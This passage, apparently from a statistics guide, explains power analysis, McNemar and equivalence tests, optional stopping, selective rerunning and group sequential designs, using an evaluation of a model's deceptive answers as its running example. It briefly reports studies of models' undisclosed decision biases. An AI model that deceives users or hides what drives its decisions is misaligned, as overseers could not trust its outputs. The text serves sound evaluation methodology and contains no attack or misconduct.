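In Miller's example, this is about two draws if a question costs the same as a pair of answers (r = 1). Ten draws would be best only if a question cost about 33 times as much as a pair of answers. The bell-curve approximation is also less reliable with 55 questions than with 338, and 55 questions cover fewer of the situations in which a model might deceive.

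### McNemar's test for paired yes-or-no results

When two models answer the same questions once each and every answer gets a yes-or-no grade, the standard choice is McNemar's test. It ignores questions on which the models agree, because those carry no information about which model deceives more. If b is the number of questions on which only the old model deceived, and c the number on which only the new one did, the test statistic is

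χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the two models give 80 and 60 deceptive answers to the same 400 questions. In the mild pool, typical counts would be b = 56 and c = 36, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. In the sharp pool, the counts would be 32 and 12, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of 0.06 for both pools.

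To plan for this test, the experimenter estimates ψ, the share of questions on which the models will disagree, and then needs roughly 7.85ψ/δ² questions. In the mild pool ψ is 23%, which gives about 720 questions, close to the result of Miller's formula for one draw. The experimenter can estimate ψ from a pilot in which both models answer the same questions, but not from two published scores, which don't show which questions each model failed.

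### Planning for several comparisons

A developer who tests ten useless training changes at an alpha of 5% has a 40% chance of at least one false positive, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at or below 5% by dividing alpha by the number of tests. For ten tests, the threshold becomes 0.005, and the sample size required in the deception example rises from 903 to 1,531 questions per model. For 100 tests, it rises to 2,149. The required sample size grows slowly with the number of tests, but an experimenter has to count the tests before choosing it.

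*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compares 37 models, which makes 666 pairs. With 100 paired observations, the minimum detectable effect for one comparison is 0.28 standard deviations. Correcting for all 666 comparisons raises it to 0.48, and detecting an effect of 0.28 would then take about three times as many observations.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and rejects at least as often. It compares the smallest p-value with alpha divided by the number of tests, the next with alpha divided by one less than that number, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings instead of the chance of having any. Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026), in *Memory Canonicalization*, applied all three when testing whether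 different models interpret an AI assistant's stored memories more consistently after the memories are rewritten to be clearer. The smallest of their six p-values was 0.010, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083, and none of the six results was significant under any of the corrections.

### Power by simulation

Some designs fit no standard formula, for instance because the questions come in groups of different sizes or the grader uses an unusual scale. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe a general method:

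1. Write a program that generates artificial data like the data the experiment will produce, with the effect set to a chosen size.
2. Generate a dataset of the planned size and run the planned test on it.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The power is the share of datasets that give a significant result in the right direction.

In one example, 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. A sample of 100 people detects the preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 does so only about 30% of the time. An experimenter can also set the effect to zero in the same simulation and check that the test gives false positives only 5% of the time. This check would expose an analysis that treats related questions as independent, as long as the simulated data include the relationship.

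A simulation can overestimate power if its assumptions are wrong. DiGiuseppe and Robison ran 10,000 simulated experiments, assuming that background variables such as people's earlier beliefs would explain half of the variation in the outcome. They concluded that they needed 500 people per group for 90% power. In the real data, their model explained only 16% of the variation. The standard error was therefore 0.056 standard deviations instead of the 0.045 implied by their assumption, and power to detect their smallest effect of interest was about 76%. Running the simulation under several assumptions, as Card and colleagues recommend, would have shown how much power depended on this one.

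### What real evaluations can detect

In 2020, Card and colleagues estimated minimum detectable effects for GLUE, then a popular set of language-understanding tests, and compared them with the average improvement that papers had claimed:

| Test | Examples | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
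| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 points | 0.36 points |

On the first three tests, typical improvements were too small to detect reliably. Most of the papers reported no significance test, so Card and colleagues estimated the missing results and predicted that only about half of the claimed improvements would have been significant. Studies with human raters also had trouble detecting small differences. The most common design at a major 2019 conference used three raters and 100 items, which in typical conditions could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

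Small samples remain common. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on the brands that language models recommend, calculates the statistical power of earlier studies that repeated each query five times. A comparison between two sets of five answers had a 15% to 19% chance of detecting even a large effect.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, give a fuller account of what their design could detect. They looked for attributes that sway a model's decisions but don't appear in its written reasoning. Seven models judged pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one attribute, such as gender or fluency in Spanish. The researchers compared the decisions with McNemar's test and corrected for testing 30 to 190 attributes on each model. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, and assuming that the decisions differed in 20% of them, the minimum detectable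 effect was about 4 to 5 percentage points. The actual share was between 5% and 20%, so many of the tests could detect smaller effects.

The study found 52 biases, averaging 3.4 points. The 95% intervals for 17 of them include zero, even though all 52 were significant at a threshold much stricter than the usual 5%. This seems to be because the intervals ignore the pairing. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6.0 points more often for minority applicants, with a reported interval of 2.7 to 9.3 points. The p-value from the paired test implies an interval of roughly 4.4 to 7.6.

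Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) report minimum detectable effects for all 35 benchmarks in MedHELM, a suite of medical tasks, averaged over pairs drawn from nine models. These effects range from 0.007 on MedDialog, where models summarise conversations between doctors and patients, to 0.092 on RaceBias, where models judge whether an answer is racially biased. Most of the lowest values are for writing tasks, probably because grades on a scale vary less than right-or-wrong marks.

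MedHELM cites these minimum detectable effects as evidence that the differences between models are significant. But a minimum detectable effect describes a design and can't show that any particular difference is significant. MedHELM also ranks models by the share of comparisons they win, so a 1-point lead on RaceBias counts as much as a 15-point lead. The top two models, with win rates of 66% and 64%, may not really differ.

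### Small evaluations exaggerate the effects they find

An underpowered evaluation misses most real effects and tends to overstate the ones it finds. With 400 questions per model, an observed drop in deception must be at least 5.3 points to be significant. If the true drop is 5 points, every significant drop is therefore an overestimate. The table shows how this depends on evaluation size, leaving out the rare significant results in the wrong direction.

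| Questions per model | Power | Smallest significant drop | Average significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 10.5 points | 13.3 points |
| 400 | 46% | 5.3 points | 7.3 points |
| 903 | 80% | 3.5 points | 5.6 points |

A developer who uses 100 questions and acts only on significant results will think the training is more than twice as effective as it is. Statisticians call this exaggeration a type M (magnitude) error. They call a significant result in the wrong direction a type S (sign) error. With 100 questions, about one in 80 significant results would be a type S error, showing that the new training increases deception.

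Low power also makes a larger share of significant results false. Suppose a developer tests 100 training changes, of which ten cut deception by 5 points and 90 do nothing. With 80% power, the developer would find about eight of the real improvements, along with two false ones. With 15% power, the developer would find only one or two real improvements and still two false ones.

Jarmak describes a similar disappointment with a tool for testing coding agents. One set-up scored 0.054 higher than another on five tasks, mostly because it scored 0.300 higher on one of them. After three repeats of each set-up, its overall lead was 0.0035 and its lead on that task was zero.

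The study of hidden biases probably exaggerates its effect sizes somewhat too, because a small bias is more likely to pass the study's strict thresholds when chance has made it look larger. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that readers should treat the effect sizes as lower bounds because the thresholds remove borderline findings. That removal does make 52 a conservative count of biases, but it doesn't make the estimated sizes conservative. Rerunning the 52 comparisons on fresh applications would give fairer estimates.

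### A non-significant result is not evidence of safety

Suppose the developer has trained the model to be faster and wants to know whether this made it more deceptive. With 400 questions per model, the old version deceives on 20% and the new one on 22%. The p-value is about 0.49, so the developer might report "no significant increase in deception", even though the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 3.6 percentage points to a rise of 7.6. The data are therefore compatible with the deception rate having risen by more than a third.

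Using a test for differences in this way gives a developer who wants to report that a change was safe a reason to ask fewer questions. If the true rate had risen from 20% to 25%, an evaluation with 100 questions per model would miss the increase about 86% of the time.

Vadnere and Lonarkar handle one of their own null results more carefully. Clearer memories improved factual agreement between models by 0.009, which was not significant, but their minimum detectable effect was about 0.033. They conclude that they can't tell a small effect from none. They also estimate that detecting an effect of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many memories. That estimate is less trustworthy than the minimum detectable effect, because they calculated it by using the noisy 0.009 as the true effect.

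Calculating power from the observed effect has the same flaw, and Jarmak warns against it, as do Card and colleagues. The calculation only restates the p-value, so a result exactly at the 5% threshold has an "observed power" of about 50%, whatever the size of the study. Readers of a null result learn more from the confidence interval and the minimum detectable effect.

### Testing for "no important difference"

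An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that any difference is smaller than a margin, m, which the experimenter sets in advance. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least m in one direction or the other. The usual method, called TOST for "two one-sided tests", tests separately whether the difference is above −m and below +m. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the experimenter can conclude that any difference is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m.

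With a margin of 5 points, the evaluation of the faster model fails this test because its 90% interval runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 6.7. If 1,600 questions per model had given the same scores, the interval would run from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 4.4, and the developer could claim that any change in deception was smaller than 5 points.

A power analysis works here as well. If the two models really have the same 20% rate, showing this to within 5 points with 80% power takes

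n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05²

or about 1,100 questions per model. If the developer only needs to rule out an increase, one of the two tests is enough and the number falls to about 790. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The requirement grows quickly if the new model is slightly worse. With a true increase of 2 points, it takes about 2,280 questions per model to show that the increase is below 5.

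*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to claims that a compressed model is "near-lossless", meaning practically as good as the original. Its registered plan states that "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models. None of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, and the margin was 10, so the paper calls the two versions practically equivalent. That margin is reasonable for the benchmark, whose difficulty levels also have a tolerance of 10 points, but it would be too wide for choosing between two models that differ by 3 points.

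The margin is the hardest part to justify, and researchers often base it on something other than the decision the evaluation will inform. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the gap between its groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and also reports results for margins of 3 and 7. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human annotators typically disagree by more than that. This reason is weak, because disagreements over single texts can average out while a 3-point difference between two systems persists. Reporting several margins is sensible because it lets readers apply their own.

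Another approach is to report the smallest equivalence margin that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether models can report on their own computation, does this because with more than 11,000 paired trials even a trivial effect would be significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does the same but notes that a margin taken from the data only rules out larger effects and doesn't establish equivalence. In one comparison with 33 observations, the smallest supported margin was 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper calls that result inconclusive. This caution seems right, because if experimenters could choose the margin after seeing the data, every evaluation would show equivalence at some margin.

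Some evaluations test whether a behaviour is rare enough in a single model. If a model gives no deceptive answers to n independent questions, the 95% upper limit on its rate of deceptive answers is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 questions with no deceptive answers, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Passing an equivalence test once also provides little evidence about a series of changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* notes that its limits don't rule out small effects slowly building up over repeated rounds. If each new version of a model deceived 2 percentage points more often than the last, every version could pass a test with a 5-point margin, but after five versions the rate would have risen from 20% to 30%. Comparing each version with the original model as well as with its predecessor would detect this increase.

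## What goes wrong when sampling stops at a favourable result?

Power calculations like these assume that the experimenter tests once, at the planned end. Suppose the developer's new training does nothing, so that the old and new models both deceive on 20% of questions. If an experimenter asks each model 400 questions and tests once at the 5% level, about 50 in every 1,000 such experiments will show a significant difference by chance. If the experimenter also tests halfway, after 200 questions per model, and stops on a significant result, the number rises to about 83:

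1. At 200 questions, 50 of the 1,000 experiments are significant by chance. The experimenter stops and reports an effect.
2. The other 950 continue to 400 questions.
3. If all 1,000 had continued, 50 would be significant at 400 questions. But only about 17 of those were already significant at 200, because the second half of the questions brings new luck.
4. The other 33 are additional false positives.

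About 33 of the 50 experiments that stopped early would no longer have been significant if they had continued to 400 questions. The experimenter never learns this, because sampling stops at the first favourable result.

### How quickly the errors build up

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect of repeated looks in 1969. Ludbrook, in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003), reproduces some of their results, and Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives a longer list that agrees with them. It covers two-sided tests at the 5% level, with equally spaced looks and no real effect:

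| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one significant result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

These percentages count differences in both directions. For an experimenter who would stop only for a drop in deception, the rates are roughly half as large, except in the last row.

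Ten independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but ten looks at one growing dataset do so only 19% of the time because the looks share data. The correlation between the test statistics at two looks is √(n₁/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. It is 0.71 for looks at 200 and 400 questions and 0.94 for looks at 350 and 400, so a look soon after the last one adds little risk of a false positive.

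The risk of a false positive grows fastest while the sample is small, because a few new observations can then change the result a lot. Szucs (2016), in *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, simulated a million datasets with no effect and tested each one at six observations and again after every new observation up to 30. At any given size, 5% of the datasets were significant, but the share that had been significant at least once passed 10% by the tenth observation and 15% by the sixteenth.

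Psychologists know the problem best from Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*. Their simulated researcher compares two groups that don't differ, starts with 10 or 20 observations per group, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 per group. The false-positive rate depends on how often the researcher tests:

| New observations per group between tests | Starting with 10 per group | Starting with 20 per group |
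|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.1% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| 20 | 12.7% | 10.4% |

Even one extra test raises the false-positive rate. A researcher who tests at 20 observations per group, and adds 10 more only if the result isn't significant, has a false-positive rate of 7.7%. Simmons et al. cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop by looking at interim results, and found that many of their own colleagues thought the effect on false positives was trivial.

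Testing after every pair produces fewer false positives with yes-or-no grades than with measurements that follow a bell curve. In the 1969 results that Ludbrook reproduces, the false positive rate for yes-or-no grades is 11% over 20 pairs and 23% over 100, compared with 25% and 37% for bell-curve measurements. The yes-or-no rates are lower because five pairs that all favour the same side give a p-value of only 0.06, so the first five tests can't produce a false positive. An evaluation that tests after every hundred questions can produce one at its first test, so the bell-curve numbers are the better guide.

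Writing down a sample size doesn't prevent any of this if researchers don't stick to it. Pocock describes a survey of 40 cancer trials, 34 of which had a number of patients specified in advance. Yet researchers had analysed the results of 33 of the 40 while the trial was still running, and of the 38 trials for which they answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

Ludbrook describes a more respectable-looking version, in which a researcher whose p-value is just above 0.05 uses the data to re-estimate the sample size needed, collects that many observations and tests again. Ludbrook calls this "not unreasonable" and reports an argument that the final test needs no correction. That argument seems wrong, because the researcher would have stopped if the first test had been significant, so there were two chances of a false positive despite the power calculation between them.

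### Peeking also finds more real effects

*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that optional stopping raises power as well as the false-positive rate, so its effect on the reliability of findings needs a calculation. Take again the 100 training changes of which only ten work, each cutting deception from 20% to 15%. These are the average numbers of apparent improvements under three policies:

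| Questions per model | Real improvements found | False ones |
|---|---|---|
| 400, one test | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 400, then 400 more if not significant | 7.8 | 3.7 |
| 800, one test | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Optional stopping finds many more real improvements than a single test at 400 questions, and about a third of the findings are false with either method. It therefore does less harm here than you would expect from the false-positive rate alone. But the benefit comes from the extra questions rather than the extra test, since a developer who planned on 800 questions from the start would find nearly as many real improvements and fewer false ones. Stopping early saves only about 5% of the questions.

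The calculation also depends on some of the 100 changes being real improvements. If none of them works, optional stopping only produces more false findings.

### Sampling with no maximum

The last row of the table of looks follows from a theorem about random sums, the *law of the iterated logarithm*. Let S_n be the sum of n independent deviations from the true mean, each with variance σ². *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026), a paper on decision theory, states the law in its standard form:

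limsup S_n / √(2nσ² log log n) = 1, with probability 1

The "limsup" is the highest level to which the ratio keeps returning, however long the sampling lasts. A significance test compares S_n with a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, such as 1.96σ√n. Measured in standard deviations, the sum keeps returning to about √(2 log log n). This level grows without limit, so the sum must eventually cross 1.96 or any other fixed threshold.

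Robbins (1952) pointed out in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* that an "unscrupulous experimenter" who keeps sampling until the test is significant is sure to succeed eventually, even if the null hypothesis is true and the threshold is very strict. His test looks for an effect in one direction only, so the result also applies to an experimenter who will accept only a drop in deception. Robbins adds that this need not involve deceit, since the experimenter and the statistician "are often the same person".

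"Eventually" can be a very long time. The level √(2 log log n) is 2.29 at a million observations and only 2.46 at a billion. The number of opportunities for a favourable result by chance depends on the proportion by which the sample grows, so going from 1,000 questions to 10,000 adds about as many as going from 100 to 1,000. Robbins's upper bound on the error depends on the ratio of the largest permitted sample to the smallest. He suggests that if a fixed size is too rigid, the statistician can at least set a minimum and a maximum.

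The theorem also doesn't imply that the effect will be large. As the sample grows, the two models' scores converge on their true rates, and smaller differences become significant. With a million questions per model and a deception rate of 20%, a difference of 0.11 percentage points is significant. An experimenter who samples for that long can get a p-value below 0.05 but has almost no chance of also finding a 5-point drop.

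### Repeating the whole run

Selective rerunning starts again from nothing each time, so a disappointing first run doesn't weigh down the next one. If there is no effect and each run is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 runs is significant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If the experimenter will accept only a drop in deception, each run has a 2.5% chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one across all the runs is 40%. If a change in either direction counts, 15 independent runs give a false positive about as often as 1,000 looks at one growing dataset. The 15 runs need 15 times as many answers as one run, whereas extra looks need no additional answers, but this requirement offers little protection when answers are cheap to generate.

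Many evaluations have a target score instead of a significance test. Suppose a model passes each of 200 questions with probability 0.70, and the developer's rule is that it must score at least 75%. The model isn't good enough, and a single run would usually show this, because the chance of passing 150 or more questions is only 7%. The chance that at least one of 20 runs reaches the target is 76%. The table shows both calculations, along with the average score of the best run:

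| Runs | At least one significant result, with no effect | At least one score of 75% | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 10% | 13% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 23% | 30% | 73.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 51% | 74.9% |
| 20 | 64% | 76% | 76.0% |
| 100 | 99% | over 99% | 77.9% |

### How much a rerun can change

The target-score example shows the largest effect rerunning can have, because every question has the same 70% chance and all the noise comes from the draws. On a real benchmark, questions differ in difficulty, and rerunning the same questions redraws only the within-question noise.

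Suppose instead that the model always passes 120 of the 200 questions, never passes 40, and passes the other 40 half the time. Its expected score is still 70%, but now it must pass at least 30 of the 40 uncertain questions to reach the target. The chance of reaching it is 0.1% in one run and about 2% in at least one of 20 runs. If the experimenter draws 200 new questions of the same kind for every run, the mix of questions also varies, and the chances return to 7% and 76%.

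An experimenter who reruns the same questions can still benefit from an easy set. If the set happens to contain 126 questions that the model always passes, 34 that it never passes and 40 that it passes half the time, the model's expected score is 73%. One run then has about a 13% chance of reaching 75%, and 20 runs have a 94% chance of reaching it at least once. The gain from rerunning depends on how much the answers vary and on how far the model's expected score on those questions is from the target.

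Repeating only the failed questions is much more effective. With the original set of 120, 40 and 40, giving each failure one more try raises the expected score from 70% to 75%, and the model reaches the target more often than not. The score is then the share of questions the model can pass in two attempts, but the report doesn't mention the second attempt. An experimenter can do this innocently, for example by rerunning tasks that seem to have crashed. Using a rule for detecting crashes that ignores the grade avoids the problem.

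Szucs simulated a similar practice by repeatedly replacing the least favourable of 16 observations with a random new one. After two replacements, the false-positive rate was nearly 20%. The bias came entirely from choosing which observations to discard, since each new one was unbiased.

### The reported effect is too large

Besides making false findings more common, selective rerunning inflates the scores themselves. If the runs are independent and their scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of k runs is

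E[best of k] ≈ μ + c_k σ

where c_k is 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Most of the exaggeration comes from the first few runs. In the target-score example σ is 3.2 points, so the best of five runs is already almost 4 points too high, and the best of 20 is 6 points too high. For the benchmark on which only 40 questions are uncertain, σ is 1.6 points, and the best of 20 averages about 73%.

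An experimenter might instead stop at the first run that reaches 75%. That run scores 76.1% on average, whether it is the second or the fiftieth, so readers cannot tell from its score how many runs came before it.

The same formula applies to comparisons. If training has no effect and each run asks each model 400 new questions, the best of 20 runs will show, on average, a 5.3-point drop in deception. That exceeds the developer's smallest effect of interest, so checking the estimate against that threshold doesn't reliably catch selective rerunning, although it does catch the tiny differences that come from very long sampling.

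Researchers can also select a run by its training seed. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods for training models on their own outputs, tested one majority-vote method on three seeds. Accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. The average change was close to zero, but a paper that reported only the first seed could have claimed a 4-point gain.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured this kind of selection on a large collection of tabular datasets, using conventional machine-learning models instead of language models. Reporting the best of ten seeds raised the AUC by 0.045 on average and inflated it on 92% of datasets. The inflation disappeared once datasets reached 5,000 rows, which fits the formula, since σ shrinks as the test set grows.

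Optional stopping also exaggerates effects, especially when it ends an experiment early, because a small sample needs a larger difference to reach significance. The false positives that end an experiment after the fewest questions therefore show the largest apparent effects.

### What can be repaired afterwards

Optional stopping keeps all the data, so if the experimenter planned when to look at the results, a group sequential test can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by using a stricter threshold at each look. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount how McPherson explained the problem to doctors in two pages. He showed that ten looks raise the false-positive rate to nearly 20% and urged doctors to specify the number and timing of looks in the trial protocol. Without a plan, the correction is less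 certain because nobody knows how many more looks the experimenter would have taken if the results had stayed unfavourable.

After selective rerunning, the reader sees only one run. If that run has a p-value of 0.03 and was the only one, the p-value is correct. But if it was the best of 20 independent runs, the chance of getting at least one p-value that low with no effect is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. Readers can make this correction if they know the number of runs, but they cannot work out that number from the reported run.

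Having the results of the other runs is better still. In the original target-score example, 20 runs of 200 questions give 4,000 answers, and their average would have a 95% interval of about 1.4 points on either side. An average near 70% would therefore show clearly that the model falls short of 75%. Reporting only the best run gives a 76% chance of a false pass, but reporting all 20 would almost always give the right answer.

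If the other runs are gone, the best option is for the experimenter to commit to reporting the result of a new run, whatever it is. The inadequate model would have only a 7% chance of passing that run.

Specification search can also hide failed attempts without changing the data. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models each searched for an analysis over ten rounds on data with no effect, and false positives rose from the expected 5% to between 9.6% and 12.5%. Ten independent runs would have given 40%, but these analyses all used the same outcomes, so their errors overlapped. A search that also collected new data for each analysis would lose the partial protection this overlap provides.

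## How can results be checked at planned points during a run?

Checking the results twice at the 5% level gives a false-positive rate of 8.3%. An experimenter can avoid this by planning the checks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each one, so that the chance of a false positive across all the checks stays at 5%. Statisticians call this a *group sequential test*. It became common in medicine, where researchers have ethical reasons to end a trial as soon as the answer is clear. In experiments on language models, the usual reason to stop early is to reduce cost.

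### From the correlation between looks to a threshold

Suppose two models have each answered n₁ questions by the first look and n₂ by the second. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sums of the differences between their scores at those looks, and let σ² be the variance of the difference on one question. If the training had no effect, both sums average zero, and the test statistics are Z₁ = S₁/(σ√n₁) and Z₂ = S₂/(σ√n₂).

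The second sum is the first sum plus a contribution from new questions, which is independent of the old ones. The covariance of S₁ and S₂ is therefore just the variance of S₁, or n₁σ². Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

corr(Z₁, Z₂) = n₁σ² / (σ√n₁ × σ√n₂) = √(n₁/n₂)

Zhang explains in *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials* that the same structure holds for most standard tests if the number of questions is replaced by "information", which is 1 divided by the squared standard error.

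Knowing the correlations, a designer can choose thresholds b₁ to b_K for K looks so that, with no effect,

P(|Z₁| < b₁, …, |Z_K| < b_K) = 0.95

Software finds this probability by numerical integration, one look at a time. For two equally spaced looks with the same threshold, b is 2.18, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.029. The Bonferroni correction would require 0.025 at each look, because it doesn't account for the data that the looks share. The gap is wider with five looks, where the p-value threshold is 0.0158 and the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01.

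### Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming thresholds

Many sets of thresholds satisfy the equation. Pocock's design, from 1977, uses the same threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's, from 1979, starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it in proportion to 1/√j, where j is the number of the look. For five looks and a two-sided alpha of 5%, Zhang gives these values:

| Look | Pocock threshold | Pocock p-value | O'Brien–Fleming threshold | O'Brien–Fleming p-value |
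|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 2.28 | 0.0225 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 2.04 | 0.0413 |

Stricter thresholds reduce power, so the experimenter has to plan for a larger maximum sample. At 80% power, the maximum is 1.23 times the fixed sample size for Pocock and 1.03 times for O'Brien–Fleming. The deception test, which needs 903 questions per model with a single look, would need up to 1,111 with Pocock or 930 with O'Brien–Fleming.

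For 90% power, Zhang also gives the average sample size when the planned effect is real as 0.68 times the fixed size for Pocock and 0.75 times for O'Brien–Fleming. The table uses these figures for the deception test, with batches rounded to 293 and 249 questions. The last column, for training that has no effect, follows from the thresholds.

| Design | Maximum questions per model | Average if deception falls from 20% to 15% | Average if nothing changes |
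|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1,209 | 1,209 | 1,209 |
| Pocock, five looks | 1,465 | 820 | 1,430 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 1,245 | 910 | 1,240 |

The Pocock design stops after the first batch if deception has fallen by about 7.6 points, which happens 21% of the time when the true drop is 5 points. The O'Brien–Fleming design requires a drop of more than 15 points to stop then, and almost never does. At the second look, Pocock requires a drop of 5.4 points and O'Brien–Fleming requires 7.8. At the last look, they require 3.4 and 3.1 points, respectively.

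Pocock's design can save questions, but if the experiment runs to its full 1,465 questions, a p-value of 0.03 is not significant, although it would have been in a single planned test. This is rarer with O'Brien–Fleming, whose final threshold is 0.041. Zhang reports that such conservative designs are preferred for most clinical trials, partly because most trials do not find a difference and partly because early data are less reliable.

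In *Group Sequential Designs Applied in Psychological Research*, Weigl and Ponocny (2020) use a compromise between the two designs, with two looks, that raises the maximum sample by only 3.4%. They applied it after the fact to questionnaire answers from 176 people, comparing women's and men's views of their own lives. The p-value at the halfway point was 0.008, below the threshold of 0.015, so the study could have stopped after 88 people.

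More elaborate optimisation seems to add little to Pocock's design if the aim is a small average sample. In three comparisons, the optimised designs in *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) had expected sample sizes 5% to 9% smaller than Pocock's. They were 24% to 33% smaller than O'Brien–Fleming's, but that design isn't meant to stop early.

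### When the looks don't happen on schedule

These thresholds assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks, and real experiments often depart from that schedule. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes a trial of propranolol in 3,837 heart-attack patients. The trial's monitoring board planned seven looks with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds. At the sixth, the test statistic was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and the board ended the trial almost a year early. Critics pointed out that the board had scheduled its meetings by calendar date, so the looks did not come after equal numbers of deaths.

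That experience led to *alpha-spending*, which Lan and DeMets (1983) introduced in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*. Instead of fixing the looks, the experimenter fixes a function α(t), the share of the false-positive rate that the test may have used up by the time it has collected a fraction t of the maximum sample. The function starts at 0 and reaches alpha at t = 1. These two functions roughly reproduce the classic designs:

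O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z_{α/2}/√t)

Pocock type: α(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. For a two-sided test at 5%, the experimenter uses α = 0.025 in each direction. Halfway through the sample, the Pocock type has used 62% of the permitted error and the O'Brien–Fleming type only 6%.

At the first look, the experimenter sets the threshold so that the chance of crossing it when there is no effect is α(t₁). At the second, the chance of crossing for the first time, again with no effect, must be α(t₂) − α(t₁). Neither calculation involves future looks, so the experimenter doesn't need to know when they will happen. If an outage delays the deception test's first look from 20% of the maximum sample to 30%, the p-value required at that look changes from 0.015 to 0.021 with the Pocock type.

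An experimenter could abuse this flexibility by adding looks when the result is close to the threshold. DeMets and Lan report that the effect on the false-positive rate is very small with either of these functions, even if a strong trend leads the experimenter to more than double the frequency of looks. In the worst case, with a badly chosen function and deliberate effort, the false-positive rate can double. An automated evaluation has little need for irregular looks, so the plan can fix the timing of looks and use the spending function only if the run is interrupted. The plan must also fix the maximum sample, because t is undefined without it.

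### Stopping because success looks unlikely

Suppose again that a developer tests 100 training changes, of which ten cut deception by 5 points and 90 have no effect. With five looks and 90% power, the average test would use about 1,370 questions per model under Pocock and 1,200 under O'Brien–Fleming, compared with 1,209 for a single test. Stopping early for success therefore saves few or no questions when successes are rare.

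*Futility stopping* helps here by ending an experiment when the interim result makes success unlikely. In a design with 900 questions per model, suppose only a drop in deception counts as success, so the false-positive rate is 2.5%. The developer checks the results once, after 450 questions per model, and stops unless the observed drop is at least 2.5 points, or one standard error. This rule ends 84% of the tests of changes that have no effect at the halfway point, and the average over all 100 changes falls to about 550 questions per model. The rule also ends 16% of the tests of real improvements. Some of those would have failed at the end anyway, so power falls only from 80% to between 74% and 76%, depending on the final threshold.

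That threshold depends on whether the futility rule is *binding*, meaning that the developer always stops tests that look hopeless at the halfway point. Some of these tests would otherwise recover by luck and become false positives at the end. If they are always stopped, the final threshold can drop from 1.96 to 1.85 standard errors while keeping the false-positive rate at 2.5%. Jennison (2024), in *Group Sequential Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation*, shows the general version of this calculation, which counts only the paths that stayed between the two boundaries at every earlier look.

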